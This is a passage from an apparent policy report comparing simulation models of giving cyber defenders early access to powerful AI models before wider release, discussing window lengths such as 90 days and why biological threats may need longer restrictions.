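Some of the benefit may have reached firms outside the programme. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They apparently moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos. Part of the decline may predate the launch, since their reports on Glasswing firms' code were already falling slowly in 2025.

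### Why two models give different advice

Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80 to 95% of their simulations. A defenders-first window was best in 31% of Commey's simulations. The two models differ mainly in the policy options they include and the parameters they vary.

In the game that Landolt and colleagues designed, each turn lasts a week and each task has a fixed chance of success per turn. They had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five expert personas to estimate those chances for several models. By these estimates, a defender with Mythos takes about ten weeks on average to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. An attacker takes about seven weeks to find the flaw and build an attack with Mythos, but almost twelve with only Opus 4.6. Early access therefore puts the average defender ahead of the average attacker, which is the core of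 their argument.

They then drew 150 sets of success rates for each of four model upgrades, to account for disagreement within the panel. The share of draws in which early access came out ahead ranged from 80% for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to 95% for the step to Mythos. In the main Mythos case, early access reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

In the game, the developer can release the model to everyone, give it to defenders first, or keep it from both sides. Attackers stay a generation behind until the window ends, so s and k are both zero, which makes early access look safer than it is. But the attackers care only about doing damage, not about cost, which overstates the harm from any policy.

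Commey compares four policies: hosted access under the developer's control, early access for defenders followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication of weights with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. The 2,048 simulations vary 13 inputs, including how much misuse comes from petty attackers and how much society gains from open models.

| Policy | Share of Commey's simulations in which it is best |
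|---|---|
| Weights published at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then published weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled hosted access | 18.3% |
| Weights published at once, few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey allowed for each input, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Nearly a fifth of the wins for the defenders-first window were close to ties.

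The 80 to 95% figure supports early access over immediate release to everyone, provided attackers are stuck with the older model. It doesn't show that an early-access window beats a hosted public version with safeguards, like Fable 5, because Landolt and colleagues left that option out. Commey's result is less decisive but probably more useful to a developer, because it shows what the choice depends on. Controlled access does best when petty attackers would do a lot of damage and capable ones are slow to find a substitute. Publishing weights with safeguards does better as more outside defenders use the model well.

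### Why 90 days

Ninety days is an obvious length to propose because the software industry already uses it for disclosing flaws. The earlier draft of the June executive order that R&D World mentions also included a 90-day period, but it was for government review, not for repairs by trusted partners.

A 90-day staged release gives defenders less time to patch a flaw than a 90-day disclosure deadline does. The disclosure deadline starts when a researcher reports a flaw, but recipients of a model still have to search for flaws and may find one on day 60. Anthropic follows the convention of waiting about 45 days after a patch comes out before giving details, so that users have time to install it. To fit those 45 days into a 90-day window, recipients would have to find and patch a flaw by day 45.

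The formula shows how much a longer window would add. The first three columns of results use an average deployment time of almost five months, and the last uses one month.

| Window | No rival, no leak | Rival (s = 2) | Rival and leaks (s = 2, k = 4) | One-month deployment, rival (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19% | 17% | 15% | 59% |
| 3 months | 46% | 38% | 26% | 83% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 29% | 86% |
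| 12 months | 92% | 55% | 29% | 86% |

If leaks to attackers are frequent, extending the window beyond three months gains almost nothing. If leaks are rare and deployment is slow, extending it from three months to six gains 12 points or more. But a one-month window with fast deployment does better than a year with slow deployment, at least when a rival is coming. Spending on testing and installing patches may therefore improve safety more than lengthening the window.

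The formula can't pick the best length by itself, because a longer window never lowers P. It leaves out the harm of waiting, which falls mainly on defenders without access. Landolt and colleagues do include a penalty for delay, and their best window for Mythos is 24 weeks, or 168 days. That number is sensitive to their assumptions. They assume defenders face two flaws at once, and with one flaw the window halves to 84 days, close to 90. It also depends on the penalty they assigned to each week of delay, a value nobody has measured. They say their model identifies a strategy and not a precise duration.

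Commey's best window is 1.72 years in the standard case, but the model capped the window at two years, and Commey warns against treating the result as a recommendation. A single number from any of these calculations would imply more precision than the calculation supports.

It would make more sense to tie the end of the window to defenders' progress. Commey suggests milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of the open-source code that others rely on. But milestones alone would give slow recipients no reason to hurry, the problem disclosure deadlines were meant to solve. A developer could set a deadline of, say, 90 days and extend it only if recipients were making measurable progress and attackers still had nothing comparable.

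BSA's *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, a proposal from a software industry group, doesn't specify how long restrictions should last. It asks that organisations know the expected duration in advance and that restrictions end once equivalent or nearly equivalent systems become available. A rival model that only vetted customers can fully use shouldn't meet that second condition, but a comparable open-weight model should. Keeping the restriction after such a model is available would mainly hold back defenders, though it may still stop attackers who can't run the open model themselves.

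The end of the window also matters less if the public version has safeguards that work. Commey's window ends when the weights are published, which gives attackers full access to the model. If a developer instead released a hosted model whose refusals held perfectly, defenders could keep working after release, and their chance against a rival would be 56% with slow deployment, instead of the 38% for a three-month window. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests that a developer shouldn't count on the full gain.

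A window of any length helps only the organisations that can act on it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, ports and water companies need finished tools and people to install them more than they need access to a model. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit those defenders, and send engineers to the ones with few staff. This would raise m in the formula and increase the share of systems that m applies to.

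### Why biology may be different

Ee and Kraprayoon expect windows like this to become relevant in other areas, including biology, and think the basic problem of adapting in time will be similar. But defenders there have much weaker tools for solving it.

A model that finds a software flaw gives defenders most of what they need to repair it, and the repair removes that flaw from every computer that installs it. But a model that helps someone make a virus more dangerous doesn't necessarily give defenders a treatment, and they might have to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine, which was developed extraordinarily fast, got emergency authorization in the US about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

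An 11-month average would make m about 1.1. The formula would then give a 24% chance of success in a three-month window with no rivals or leaks, which is far too high because nobody can complete vaccine trials in three months. Even a much longer window may not be enough. Ee and Kraprayoon, who use the pandemic as an analogy for cyber defence, point out that China kept the virus out for two years but still suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened, because its vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them.

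Biological defenders also have to prepare for a threat they may not be able to specify. A software maker can search its own code for the flaws an attacker would find, but a health ministry has no equivalent way to find and fix the weaknesses in its population's immune systems.

Some biological defences could be quicker. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks for dangerous sequences within weeks, and early access to a model might help them test those checks. Attackers also face more obstacles in biology. They need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice, so good advice from a model might take longer to lead to an attack.

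Both differences are reasons to withhold the dangerous capability for longer and rely less on a head start. A few months can be enough to repair a browser, but a developer that plans to release everything after 90 days would need to name a biological defence that will be ready by then.
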